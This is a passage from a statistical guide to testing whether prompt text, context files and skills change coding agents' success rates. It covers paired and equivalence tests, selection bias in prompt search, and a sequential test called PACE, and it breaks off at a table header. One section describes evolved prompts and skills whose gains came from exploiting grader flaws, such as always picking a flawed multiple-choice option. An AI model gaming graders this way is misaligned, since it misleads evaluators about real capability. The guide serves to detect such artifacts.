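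An exaggerated result can also lead a team to make its follow-up test too small, as *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) describes for drug trials. Suppose the team's first test had shown a significant gain of seven points, and the team planned a second test to detect a gain of that size. It would run about 230 new tasks. If the true gain is three points, the second test has only a 22% chance of reaching significance, and the team would probably drop a prompt that works. The team can avoid this by planning for the smallest gain worth having. Estimating the effect from the new tasks alone also keeps the first result's exaggeration out of the final figure.

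## Net effects close to zero, and effects that differ between models and tasks

Many tests of prompt text end with a net effect of a point or two in either direction. The text may do nothing, but it may also help on some tasks and hurt on others, or the test may be too small to show a real effect. An average across models can also hide a text that works for one model and not for another, though chance easily produces such differences between models.

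### Three readings of a result near zero

A net effect close to zero has three possible explanations. The prompt change may leave the agent's probability of success unchanged on every task. It may raise the probability on some tasks and lower it on others, so that gains and losses cancel. Or it may have a real average effect that the test was too small to detect. A team would drop a change that has no effect, look for the tasks that a mixed one helps, and run more tasks if it can't tell which explanation is right.

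The control described earlier, a second baseline run, helps reveal cancellation. In the invented example, about 30 pairs change between the two baseline runs. Suppose a new prompt paragraph makes ten impossible tasks reliably solvable and ten reliable tasks impossible. The net effect is zero, but about 50 pairs change instead of 30. Each count typically varies by about four between repeats, so a gap of 20 is much larger than the noise. If the paragraph shifts only three tasks each way, the gap is six, which is too small to distinguish from noise.

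Repeated runs of the same tasks can then show which ones moved. The three readings lead to different expectations:

| Reading | Interval for the net effect | Changed pairs | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect on any task | Narrow, near zero | As many as between two baseline runs | Each task's success rate stays the same |
| Gains and losses cancel | Narrow, near zero | More than between two baseline runs | Some tasks keep rising and others keep falling |
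| Test too small | Wide | Any number | Too few tasks or runs to tell |

### Equivalence tests

How narrow the interval has to be depends on the smallest effect that would matter. An ordinary significance test assumes that the effect is zero. A non-significant result is weak evidence for that assumption, since a test on five tasks would hardly ever reject it even if it were false. An equivalence test assumes instead that the effect is large enough to matter, and checks whether the data contradict this assumption.

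The team first sets a margin, for example three points in either direction. It then runs two one-sided tests, one against a true effect of +3 points or more and one against a true effect of −3 points or less. If both reject at the 5% level, the team concludes that the effect lies within the margin. An equivalent check is whether the 90% confidence interval (the estimate ± 1.645 standard errors) lies entirely inside the margin.

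In the invented example, the gain is 3 points with a standard error of 2.7, so the 90% interval runs from −1.5 to +7.5. The interval contains zero, so the gain is not significant, but it also extends beyond a margin of three or even five points. The test is therefore too small to show either that the change helps or that its effect lies within such a margin. A test on 1,500 tasks with 115 repairs and 110 regressions would have a 90% interval from −1.3 to +2.0 points, which fits inside a three-point margin.

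If the true effect is zero, the number of tasks needed for an 80% chance of showing equivalence is

N = (1.645 + 1.28)² × share of changed pairs / margin²

The 1.28 appears because both tests must succeed, and each needs a 90% chance of success to leave 80% for both. When 15% of pairs change, a margin of five points requires about 510 tasks, three points about 1,400, and two points about 3,200. Showing that a prompt makes a difference of less than three points therefore takes slightly more tasks than detecting a three-point gain, which requires about 1,300.

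A team that shortens its prompt to save tokens only needs to show that any loss is smaller than the margin. This takes one of the two tests and about 1,000 tasks for a margin of three points. In all these cases, the team has to set the margin before it sees the result, because otherwise it could always choose one wide enough to pass.

An equivalence test covers only the net effect. If a comparison finds 115 repairs and 110 regressions, a team still needs the control to know whether 225 changed pairs are normal for its agent.

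### Context files for coding agents

Gloaguen and colleagues ran four coding agents with and without repository context files. They used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, whose repositories had no such files, and 138 from CtxBench, which they built from 12 repositories whose developers had written one. Each agent attempted each task once per condition. In one condition the agent had first generated its own file with the command its makers recommend. On CtxBench there was also a condition with the developers' file. The numbers of CtxBench tasks solved were:

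| Model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 101 | 90 | 97 |
| GPT-5.2 | 90 | 94 | 94 |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 75 | 70 | 77 |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 63 | 65 | 74 |
| All four (552 runs) | 329 (59.6%) | 319 (57.8%) | 342 (62.0%) |

Generated files lowered the success rate by about half a percentage point on SWE-bench Lite (p = 0.87) and by about two points on CtxBench (p = 0.37). Developers' files raised it by 2.4 points (p = 0.21). The only significant difference was between the two kinds of file, at 4.2 points. Its p-value of 0.038 is modest evidence, given that there were four comparisons. Gloaguen and colleagues give this difference as 7%, which is a relative figure.

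These p-values come from a Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test, which compares two conditions within groups of runs and then combines the groups. If the groups were only the four models, the test would ignore the pairing by task, and the CtxBench counts would give p-values of 0.53, 0.42 and 0.15. The reported values of 0.37, 0.21 and 0.038 are all lower, so the test very probably matched runs by task. With one pair in each group, it is an approximate McNemar test. The p-values then imply that the outcome differed within about 90 to 125 of the 552 pairs in each comparison, or roughly 20%.

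This gives approximate 95% intervals of −1.3 to +6.0 points for the developers' files and −5.8 to +2.1 points for the generated files. Neither result would quite pass an equivalence test with a five-point margin. The uncertainty for new projects is probably larger, because the four agents shared the same 138 tasks, which came from only 12 repositories.

No agent ran twice under the same condition, so the study cannot show whether the files caused repairs and regressions that cancelled out. A change in 20% of task outcomes is at the upper end of what Bjarnason and colleagues' figures imply for identical runs of coding agents. The files may therefore have changed no outcomes, or they may have repaired a few tasks and broken a few others.

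The agents read the files and acted on them. They ran more tests, searched more files, and used the package manager uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. So the files changed how the agents worked but had little effect on whether they succeeded. One explanation is that the generated files mostly repeated the repository's documentation. Their overviews didn't help agents reach the relevant files sooner.

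### A small study with a tight bound

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* tested Codex on 17 tasks from three repositories and Claude Code on 15 of them. Each agent ran each of its tasks three times in each of three conditions: no context, the full context file in every prompt, or a set of wiki pages to consult when needed. Of the 288 scored runs, Claude Code succeeded in 24, 25 and 25 of its 45 per condition, respectively, and Codex in 30, 29 and 27 of its 51.

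The study includes an equivalence analysis, which is rare in this literature. It averages the three repeats for each task and resamples whole tasks. The resulting intervals put every difference between conditions within 10 points for Claude Code and 15 points for Codex. These bounds come from the intervals themselves and were not margins set in advance. The paper calls them descriptive and says they do not support an adequately powered equivalence claim.

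The bounds look too tight for so few tasks, because a small sample can easily miss the tasks that a text affects. With 15 tasks, even a study in which no outcome changed could not rule out gains much below 18 points. Resampling only reuses the tasks in the sample, most of which always passed or always failed. The study's own simulation is a better guide to its limits. In that simulation, the study would detect a true effect of 30 points only 57% of the time, and detecting an effect of 10 points would take 120 to 200 tasks.

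In the simulation, going from three repeats to ten raises the power to detect a 15-point effect from 13% to 58%. Extra repeats therefore help more than the paper suggests when it concludes that they barely help.

Four tasks were borderline for Codex, so added context was most likely to change their results. Codex passed 7 of 12 runs (58%) on these tasks without context and 5 of 12 (42%) in each of the other two conditions. These samples are too small to suggest harm or rule out a benefit.

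The failures further support the idea that the context files had nothing to offer on these tasks. In one near miss, the agent built a complete optimisation pass for a compiler but introduced a bug. In another, it retried failed logins when the task called for refreshing the login token beforehand. Nothing in the files would have prevented these mistakes. When the study reran two near misses under all three conditions with both agents, neither form of context raised the number of passes. Two tasks are too few to establish a general rule, but the explanation is specific enough to test on others.

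### Ninety-eight skills with an average near zero

In the October 2026 version of SWE-Skills-Bench, Han and colleagues tested 98 skill documents on ten tasks each, using four combinations of model and harness. The resulting 3,920 pairs are enough to estimate the average effect reliably. The average share of checks passed rose from 76.59% to 76.93%, a gain of 0.34 percentage points.

The average effects listed for the 98 skills have a standard deviation of about 3.9 points. This gives a standard error of 0.4 points and a 95% interval for the mean effect from −0.4 to +1.1 points. For skills and tasks like these, the average effect is therefore equivalent to zero for any equivalence margin above about one point.

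The reason for the small average is less certain. In 69.2% of the pairs, the result was identical with and without the skill. In 240 pairs (6.1%), the two runs differed by at least half of the checks, with 122 gains and 118 losses. This even split is equally consistent with a mixture of helpful and harmful skills and with run-to-run noise. Only a second run without the skill could show how many of the 240 differences to expect from noise alone. Han and colleagues leave repeated runs to future work.

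They offer evidence that some losses are real. In 39 of the 118 large losses, the grader found the required file missing or misplaced in the run with the skill, and never in the run without it. But this difference is largely a result of looking only at large losses. In a loss of 50 points or more, the run without the skill passed at least half of its checks, so its files were probably in place. It would be more informative to compare the 39 losses with how many of the 122 large gains had files missing from the run without the skill.

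Individual cases are more convincing. One task asked for four workflow files in a folder named ci/. The skill github-actions-templates contained a similar template whose first line placed it in a different folder. Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 followed the template and failed 14 of 16 checks, but passed all 16 without the skill. The same misplacement caused failures in two other tasks with that skill. An error that recurs across tasks and can be traced to a line of the text is good evidence that the text caused the failures.

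#### How many of the classified skills are real?

Han and colleagues ran a sign-flip test on the ten average differences for each skill. They labelled four skills "Golden" (significantly helpful), two "Harmful" and 92 "Ineffective". If no skill had any effect, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag about five of the 98, and six or more about 37% of the time. Flagging six skills is therefore no evidence that any skill works.

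The actual false-alarm rate is probably lower than 5%, because a skill with fewer than six non-zero differences cannot reach significance. Within single configurations, only 6 of 392 tests were significant, whereas a 5% rate would produce about 20. Six overall labels may therefore be somewhat more than chance would produce.

Two of the six labelled skills had the largest and most consistent effects. Viper-configuration raised the score by 17.7 points and asyncio-patterns lowered it by 17.0, each in the same direction in all four configurations. The gain from viper-configuration also has a clear mechanism, since all 40 runs with the skill used the software library that the tasks expected, compared with 20 of the 40 without it. The other four skills moved the score by 3 to 5 points, and some of those effects could easily be false alarms.

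The label "Ineffective" covers skills with large measured effects as well as skills with none. The skill asyncio-patterns lowered scores by 16 to 19 points in every configuration, but with ten tasks, no single configuration gave a significant result. The skill vitest-unit-testing is also labeled Ineffective, although it raised scores by 10.1 points overall. The average skill has an effect close to zero, but the study was too small to show whether that is true of most individual skills.

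### Benchmarks with larger gains

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a much larger benefit in *SkillsBench*. They ran 18 combinations of model and harness three times on each of 87 tasks, with and without skills written by people. The average success rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and all 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

Much of the contrast with SWE-Skills-Bench may come from the choice of tasks and skills. Contributors submitted 400 tasks, and reviewers accepted only those that were significantly easier with the skill. The skills also came from the top quarter on a quality score. Success without skills was low, which left many failures to repair. The result shows that good skills help on tasks that need them, and a team that installs an arbitrary skill should expect a smaller benefit. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not test placebo text of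 the same length as the skills.

Thirteen of the 87 tasks had lower success rates with skills. The two worst lost 7.4 points each, which is four fewer successes in the 54 runs per condition. If the average value of p(1 − p) across agents is 0.1, the difference between two sets of 54 runs has a standard deviation of about 3.3 successes even when the skill has no effect. Li and colleagues read transcripts from the negative tasks and describe three ways in which skills cause harm, such as leading the agent to use a needlessly heavy method. Some of their examples are based on a loss of 1.9 points, which is one run out of 54. The largest gains are far beyond noise, with one task going from 1 success in 54 runs to 51.

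Agents given skills they had written for themselves scored 8 to 12 points below the baseline. The text of the skills may not have caused this drop. In most of the audited runs with two of the harnesses, the agent never opened the generated skills, so their content can't explain those results. Agents that don't read the added text should score the same as the baseline, and if they don't, something else probably differs between the two sets of runs.

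In *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents*, Kevin, Raghavan and colleagues (2026) report gains from skills used at NVIDIA and skills in public catalogues. Their system, ACES, compares runs with and without a skill on tasks that usually come from the skill's author. Of 947 paired cases, 689 scored higher with the skill, 171 scored the same and 87 scored lower. The average rise was 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.

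Part of that rise comes from the scoring, because one of the six components checks whether the agent read the skill's file, which it can't do in the baseline. Kevin and colleagues therefore also report a rise of 0.18 for the two outcome measures alone. One of these is the accuracy score, which is based on five questions, including whether the agent identified the correct skill. The other, whether the agent achieved the stated goal, rose from 0.47 to 0.69, so most of the benefit probably doesn't come from credit for identifying the skill.

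The 87 negative cases have several causes. In one, the runs with the skill produced no scored result while the baseline finished. In others, the agent found the skill but then skipped a verification step or gave a truncated answer. Where Kevin and colleagues had two sets of runs for the same skill and agent, the average scores typically differed by about 0.05, so small losses and small gains are both within the noise. But noise would not produce eight times as many gains as losses.

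### What the added text costs

A text with no measurable effect on success can still make runs more expensive. In Gloaguen and colleagues' study, generated context files raised the average cost per task by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on CtxBench, and developers' files raised it by about 19%. All three increases were significant. Cost is easier to measure than success because each run yields an amount rather than just a pass or a failure.

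The cost can also help set a margin for the equivalence test. If tokens were the only expense, a 19% higher cost would be worth paying only if the agent solved at least 19% more tasks. Starting from 59.6%, that is a rise of about 11 points, well above the 6 points at the upper end of the interval for developers' files. But a failed task also takes up somebody's time, so a much smaller gain could be enough.

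Results differ widely between models around this average. With developers' files, the cost per *solved* task rose from 58 to 79 cents for GPT-5.2, but stayed at 28 cents for Qwen3-30B-Coder, which solved 11 more tasks. Parts of a file can also differ in value. When Gloaguen and colleagues removed the testing instructions from the generated files, GPT-5.2's cost per task fell from 47 to 37 cents on CtxBench and from 33 to 28 cents on SWE-bench Lite, with no significant change in success.

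Added text can occasionally save effort. In one repository in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, the context file warned that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the whole suite 3.7 times per task without the file and 2.4 times with it, and finished about 23% sooner with the file. This result comes from a post hoc analysis of five tasks, but the warning is an obvious cause.

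Kevin and colleagues varied the number of skills an agent could see. The benefit was similar with 1 to 20 skills, but runs took longer, averaging 258 seconds with one skill and 451 with 20. With 50 skills, the average run took 1,290 seconds, and only 55% of runs with the target skill passed.

### Testing whether an effect differs between groups

Suppose the team in the invented example splits its results by programming language. The 100 Python tasks had 8 repairs and 1 regression, and the 100 JavaScript tasks had 10 repairs and 11 regressions. The gain for Python is significant (p = 0.039), and JavaScript has a loss of one point. The paragraph seems to work only for Python.

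The two results have to be compared directly. The effects are +7 and −1 points, so they differ by 8. For groups with separate tasks, the standard error of the difference is

√(SE₁² + SE₂²)

The standard errors are 2.9 and 4.6 points, so the difference has a standard error of 5.4 points and a 95% interval from about −3 to +19 points (p = 0.14). The data are compatible with the same effect in both languages. A significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another are not enough to show that the groups differ.

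Detecting a difference between two effects takes many more tasks than detecting a single effect of the same size. Splitting the tasks into two equal halves doubles the variance of each half's estimate, and subtracting one estimate from the other doubles the variance again. The standard error of the difference is then twice that of the overall effect, so detecting a three-point difference between halves takes about 5,200 tasks, four times the 1,300 needed for a three-point overall effect.

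When two agents attempt the same tasks, the team can subtract one agent's change from the other's on each task, then test whether the average difference is zero. The subtraction removes whatever the two agents' changes have in common. Using the same tasks also matters because effects measured on different tasks can differ for that reason alone. Kevin and colleagues found an average rise of 0.36 with the harness OpenCode and 0.13 with Codex, but they tested the two harnesses on different numbers of skills and cases, and they warn against reading these averages as a ranking.

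With more than two groups, the team can subtract the overall average from each group's effect, divide the difference by the group's standard error, square the results and add them up. If the true effects are the same in every group, this sum will on average be one less than the number of groups. In the CtxBench results, developers' files changed the success rates of the four models by −2.9, +2.9, +1.4 and +8.0 points. If 20% of pairs changed for each model, each standard error is about 3.8 points and the sum is about 4.3, compared with an average of 3 expected by chance (p = 0.24). So there is no good evidence that the files helped some models more than others.

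Generated files may help little because they repeat existing documentation. After Gloaguen and colleagues deleted all documentation from the CtxBench repositories, the generated files improved success by 2.7% on average for three agents, compared with 0.2 points for the same agents with documentation in place. Even if the 2.7% means percentage points, the difference is about 2.5 points with a standard error of about 3, so confirming this explanation would take a larger test.

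#### Forty changes of sign

Han and colleagues conclude that a skill's value depends on the agent that uses it, partly because 40 of the 98 skills had opposite effects in Codex and in Claude Code with the model Kimi-K2.6. But about 82 skills had a non-zero change in both harnesses. If all those changes were noise, we would expect half of these skills, or 41, to have changes with opposite signs, which is almost exactly the number observed.

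Han and colleagues also point to the low correlation between a skill's effects in different configurations, which ranged from −0.11 to 0.21. Noise lowers this correlation too. Repeating the experiment in one configuration and correlating the skills' effects between the repeats would separate the two explanations. If that correlation were also near 0.1, noise would be responsible, whereas a correlation of 0.8 would mean that the skills' effects were stable within a configuration and did depend on the agent.

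The effect of one skill, vitest-unit-testing, seems to depend on the configuration. It raised the score by 41 points with Codex and GPT-5.4-mini, compared with changes of −9 to +8 points in the other three configurations. Without the skill, Codex with GPT-5.4-mini installed the required test software on only 4 of the 10 tasks, and with it on all 10. The other configurations already installed the software on 9 or 10 tasks without the skill, so there was little room for improvement. However, the 41-point gain is the most extreme of 392 results, so it would probably be smaller on a new set of tasks.

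### Grouping tasks by their own results

Teams often want to know whether a prompt helps more on hard tasks. Classifying tasks as hard if the baseline run failed and easy if it succeeded gives a misleading answer. Because of the regression to the mean described earlier, even a prompt with no effect will seem to help on hard tasks and harm easy ones.

Using several baseline runs reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose the team runs the baseline four times and calls a task hard if the agent solves it at most once and easy if the agent solves it at least three times. In the invented example, 19 of the 60 tasks that the agent solves half the time would count as hard on average, and another 19 as easy. The agent solved the 19 "hard" ones in only 20% of their baseline runs, but will solve them in 50% of new runs. Adding a paragraph that has no effect would appear to raise the success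 rate by 8 percentage points in the hard group as a whole and lower it by 5 in the easy group.

The bias is greater when tasks are selected by the effect itself. In *Evolving to Match Capabilities*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with and without skills on 607 tasks. Averaged over all the tasks, the skills gave every model a small gain, with no clear pattern between stronger and weaker models. They then selected 103 tasks, nearly all because the skill helped the two strongest models by at least 10 points on average and by at least 10 points more than it helped the three weakest. A few tasks that the strongest models had already mastered qualified through the results of the middle group of models. On the selected tasks, the strongest models gained 29.2 points and the weakest 1.2.

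The selection rule guarantees a gap of this kind. Many of the 103 tasks could also have been selected because of noise. If each model has one pass-or-fail run per condition, and identical runs disagree on 15% of tasks, the average of two models would rise by at least 10 points by chance on about 13% of tasks, or about 80 of the 607, before the rule's other conditions remove some. The 103 tasks therefore can't show that skills help strong models more than weak ones, which should be tested on the full set.

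Yang and colleagues then rewrote the skills so that weaker models could follow them. Their comparison of two rewriting methods doesn't have this problem, because both used new runs on the same tasks. Giving the rewriter detailed instructions led to scores 5 to 6 points higher than giving it a one-sentence instruction. For their longer experiment, they also reran the original skills in the same period as a new baseline, so the low scores that had led to the selection didn't inflate the gains.

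A team can avoid false patterns by grouping tasks using information that doesn't come from the runs it compares, such as the programming language, the repository or a person's estimate of the time required. If the team wants to use the agent's success rate, it can split its baseline runs as before, using some to form the groups and the rest to measure the effect. In the example, the agent would then succeed half the time on the 19 tasks wrongly labelled hard, both with and without the paragraph, and the apparent gain would vanish on average.

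## Choosing among many prompt changes

A team usually tries several prompts, perhaps ten wordings of the same advice or hundreds written by a model, and keeps whichever scores best. The winning prompt's score then overstates its effect, even if each comparison was fair, because the team chose it for a score that was partly luck.

### The best of ten useless prompts

Suppose the team in the invented example writes ten new paragraphs that have no effect and tests each on the 200 tasks. Each measured difference has a standard error of 2.7 percentage points. The largest of ten independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-scoring paragraph will appear to gain an average of 1.54 × 2.7 = 4.2 points.

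That figure assumes a new baseline run for every paragraph. Usually all ten share one baseline run, so chance error in that run shifts all ten differences by the same amount. This shared error accounts for half the variance of each difference. The rest comes from each paragraph's own run and has a standard deviation of 2.7/√2, or 1.9 points, so the expected best of the ten differences is 2.9 points. The team's original gain of three points is about what the best of ten paragraphs with no effect would show by chance.

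| Useless variants | Expected best, new baseline run for each (points) | Expected best, one shared baseline run (points) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| 50 | 6.1 | 4.3 |

Testing more prompt changes for significance also makes a false alarm more likely. If ten prompt changes have no effect and each is tested independently with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%.

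Real variants differ somewhat in quality, and then part of the winner's lead is genuine. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the size of that part. If the true effects have variance s² and the noise specific to each variant has variance e², the share of the winner's lead over the average variant that is real is

s² / (s² + e²)

If the true effects of ten prompt changes have a standard deviation of 1 point and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 1.9 points, the change that scores best would lead the average by 3.3 points. Only 22% of that lead, or 0.7 points, would be a true difference.

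Choosing a prompt and reporting its score on the same data biases the score, even though the model's weights stay fixed. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) compares choosing a prompt to tuning a setting in classical machine learning, where the same bias occurs. Public rankings have this problem too. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how a company could test many private versions of a model on the ranking site Chatbot Arena and publish only the best one.

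### Fresh tasks, Holm's correction and a comparison named in advance

The surest remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of tasks and measure its effect on another. The team picks a winner on its 200 tasks, then runs only that prompt and the baseline on tasks it did not use to choose. The new difference is unbiased, and the usual test and sample-size formula apply because there is only one comparison. Rerunning the old tasks is only a partial substitute, because those tasks may happen to suit the winner.

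Tasks stay fresh only until the team uses them to choose a prompt change. If the winning change fails the final test and the team tries the runner-up on the same tasks, it is now using the final test tasks to choose as well.

To make better use of a limited supply of fresh tasks, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, freeze a shortlist of prompts after the search, then repeatedly split the fresh tasks in two. They use one part to set each prompt's weight and the other to score the result. The average over many splits estimates how well the whole procedure of choosing a prompt performs, with a confidence interval that accounts for the choice.

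Holm's correction lets the team test all ten variants on the same tasks but requires stronger evidence. The team sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/10, or 0.005, the second with 0.05/9, the third with 0.05/8, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that is not below its threshold. That variant and all the remaining ones count as not significant. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm to at most 5%, however the tests are related.

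With 30 changed pairs, a prompt change needs at least 24 repairs and at most 6 regressions to pass the 0.005 threshold. That is a gain of nine points, compared with six for a single test. Detecting a true gain of three points would take about 2,200 tasks instead of 1,300. The correction limits false alarms, but the winner's measured gain is still too large.

A cheaper option is for the team to choose one comparison before seeing any results, such as the one testing the paragraph its engineers expect to work best. The team can judge that comparison at the ordinary 5% threshold and use the other nine to find ideas for later tests. This works well only if the team has some basis for its guess.

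### How far automatic searches overstate their gains

Prompt optimisers automate this choice and repeat it many times on the same small set of tasks. Hu and Tang had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for classifying questions, sorting bank customers' messages and solving maths problems. In each of 20 rounds, the model wrote four new versions, and the best one replaced the current instruction if it scored higher on the selection set. Hu and Tang then measured accuracy on 600 separate items.

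With 16 items in the selection set, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on that set than on separate items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. A related check compared each round's winner with the other versions, first on 16 items and then on separate ones. Depending on the setting, between 1% and 51% of the winner's lead remained on the separate items.

Established tools have the same problem. GEPA, an optimiser that rewrites a prompt after analysing its failures, reported a gain of 38.8 points on question classification with 16 validation items, when the real gain was 19.2. On the bank messages, it reported a gain of 18.8 points when the real gain was 1.2. GEPA uses these scores to choose prompts, but its developers published results on separate test sets.

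A small fresh test removes the bias but leaves a lot of noise. Scoring the starting and final instructions on 64 unused items cut the typical error of the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. That error is still as large as many of the gains a team might hope for, so a final test needs as many tasks as the sample-size formula requires.

### "The Resolution Hypothesis"

Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of search in agents on a much larger scale in *The Resolution Hypothesis*. They tested seven methods for "agent evolution", in which a model proposes changes to prompts, skills, memories or the harness. Most of the methods keep the changes that score best. The researchers made 1,030 independent evolution runs with six models on four benchmarks, and evaluated the results in over 2.1 million test runs of the agents. They hypothesize that such searches stall because the scores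 are too noisy to identify the good proposals, rather than because there are none.

#### Comparing methods

In nine papers that compare one method with another, the proposed method beat its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points across 171 results. None of the results included an estimate of variance.

Detecting a true difference of 3.4 points with 80% power would take about 5 runs of each method from scratch on SpreadsheetBench, 10 on OfficeQA, 19 on ALFWorld and 23 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. With one run per method, the best of four methods scored highest only 33% of the time on Terminal-Bench, compared with 51% to 73% on the other three benchmarks. Choosing at random would pick the best method 25% of the time.

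Much of this noise comes from evaluating each finished prompt or skill only once. If researchers evaluated each one many times, they would need only 3 evolution runs per method on Terminal-Bench instead of 23. On ALFWorld they would still need 9 instead of 19, because repeated runs of the same method there produce prompts of quite different quality.

#### Choosing between candidates

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether a search can pick the better of two skill documents. They collected 100 skills and ran each repeatedly on 11 Terminal-Bench tasks. Choosing by the outcome of one run picked the better skill 49.7% of the time, no better than chance. Language models that judged the whole run did no better, at 45% to 49%.

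A single run could hardly have done much better than 49.7%. If one skill solves a task 55% of the time and another 50%, comparing one run of each identifies the better skill only 52.5% of the time, with ties split evenly. This rises to about 62% over 18 such tasks and 84% over 200. The 49.7% therefore reflects how little information one run per candidate provides, and a search that scores each candidate on many tasks should do somewhat better.

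Stronger evidence comes from 32 complete searches with two of the methods and two models. With one run per task, the searches' own validation scores rose by 6.9 to 9.0 points. When Zeng and colleagues ran the same prompts and skills eight times on the same tasks, the scores changed by between −3.2 and +0.4 points, so practically all of the apparent progress was luck.

#### Were there good candidates to find?

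To check that helpful candidates exist, they had a model write another 100 skills and ran each skill 16 times on each of ten new tasks. The average success rate was 49.2%, and the best skill's was 57.5%. This 8.3-point lead is a result of choosing the best of 100. With 160 runs per skill, each score has a standard error of perhaps 2.5 to 3.5 points, so the best of 100 equally good skills would lead the average by 6 to 9 points by chance.

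The comparison with simulated skills of equal quality is more convincing. The agent would score an estimated 61.8% if it used the best of the 100 skills for each task. The same calculation on the simulated skills gave 58.4%. The 3.4-point difference is evidence that some skills really were better, but it is modest and depends on the statistical model. Under one alternative assumption, it shrank to 2.2 points and the intervals overlapped.

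Better evaluation seemed to help. The mean final score was 64.4% in 16 searches that scored each candidate by its average over 16 validation runs, compared with 61.4% in searches that used one run. Zeng and colleagues give no interval for this difference, and the evaluation took 16 times as much compute.

Poor proposals may also limit the search. In Hu and Tang's experiments, only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first round improved on the current instruction. A larger selection set, which gives more precise scores, led to better final instructions for classifying questions but not for maths, where there were hardly any helpful instructions to choose from.

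### Gains that come from the grader

Some published gains, of 10 to 40 points or more, are far too large to be noise. Zeng and colleagues audited the largest gains on twelve benchmarks. They read the evolved prompts and skills, picked the one rule that seemed most responsible for each gain, and added only that rule to the original prompt. Across 27 combinations of model and benchmark, this rule, usually one sentence, recovered a median of 90% of the gain.

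In SpreadsheetBench, the agent edits a spreadsheet and the grader checks the cells. The released grader did not calculate formulas, so it treated every cell containing one as empty. The added sentence was an instruction to write computed values instead of formulas. GPT-5.4 nano scored 33.5% with its original prompt, 64.6% with the evolved prompt and 62.5% with the added sentence.

Another benchmark, LiveMathematicianBench, had a flaw in 85 of its multiple-choice questions. Each included the option that one of the other answers is correct but a stronger result can be proved, and this option was always the right answer. The published skill told the model to choose it, and all of the skill's gain came from those questions.

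When Zeng and colleagues repaired the evaluations and rescored the same prompts and skills, the median gain fell from 17.6 to 0.8 points. In SpreadsheetBench, the repair hardly changed the evolved prompt's score but raised the original prompt's from 33.5% to 58.0%, because the agent had already been solving many of the tasks that the earlier evaluation counted as failures.

Gains of 5.5 to 7.6 points remained on HotpotQA, and Zeng and colleagues trace them to better article retrieval. They wrote their rules after reading the evolved text, so the audit shows that one rule was enough to produce a gain but doesn't show that the rest of the text was useless.

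A paired test can't detect this problem. A gain of 31 points on SpreadsheetBench's 281 tasks would pass any significance test and would recur on fresh tasks with the same grader. The team has to read some of the repaired tasks and check whether the baseline answers were really wrong. If the old and new answers differ mostly in format, the team can add a one-sentence format instruction to the baseline prompt and repeat the comparison.

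### PACE: betting on changed pairs

Fresh tasks are hard to supply when an agent proposes a new change every few minutes. ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, proposes a test for each candidate that can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. It treats the changed pairs as a betting game:

1. Start with a stake of 1.
2. Run the current prompt and the candidate on the next task. If both succeed or both fail, go on to another task.
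3. After a repair, multiply the stake by 1.5. After a regression, multiply it by 0.5.
4. Accept the candidate as soon as the stake reaches 20. If the tasks run out first, reject it.

If the candidate is useless, repairs and regressions are equally likely, so the average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1 and the expected stake stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, such a stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. This bound holds however often the team looks at the results, unlike the guarantee of an ordinary test.

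Eight repairs in a row are enough for acceptance, since they raise the stake to 25.6, above the threshold of 20. Seven raise it only to 17.1. In the invented example, 18 repairs and 12 regressions leave a stake of 1.5¹⁸ × 0.5¹², or about 0.36, far from acceptance. But in about 4% of the possible orders of the 30 repairs and regressions, the stake would have reached 20 along the way, and PACE would have accepted the paragraph. Because the order matters, the team should shuffle the tasks before the test begins.

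#### Results against "keep it if the score rose"

ZayxShawn compared PACE with the usual rule of keeping any change that raises the score. Small Qwen2.5 models solved school maths problems while a second model proposed edits to their prompt. Both rules used the same 40 problems in every round, and ZayxShawn used 120 other problems to check whether the accepted edits had helped.

One experiment started with a harmful instruction planted in the prompt, so removing it was a large, known improvement. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the usual rule accepted an average of 3.4 edits per run over five random seeds, and 42% of those edits brought no gain on the other problems. PACE accepted only the real improvement. Accuracy rose by 57 points with both rules. With the 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose by 74 points with PACE and 54 with the usual rule, but the usual rule's gain varied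 so much between seeds that the difference could be due to chance.

In the other experiment, no large improvement was available, and the agent's answers varied from run to run. The usual rule accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, of which 72% to 100% brought no gain, while PACE accepted at most 0.3. The smallest model lost about five points under the usual rule and none under PACE. However, this experiment used only three seeds, and Hu and Tang did not find a similar loss in their pre-registered runs. Accepting useless edits always wastes effort but seems to harm the agent only in some cases.

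### PACE against a fixed-size test

A paired test on all 40 problems did exactly as well as PACE in the planted-instruction experiment. With a gain that large, almost any paired test would succeed. The two methods differ more when the effect is smaller. In the comparison below, the fixed-size test is the one-sided McNemar's exact test, since PACE also tests only for improvements. If exactly 30 pairs change, as in the invented example, the chances of acceptance are as follows.

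| True gain on 200 tasks | Repairs as a share of changed pairs | Accepted by PACE | Accepted by the fixed-size test | Changed pairs PACE uses on average |
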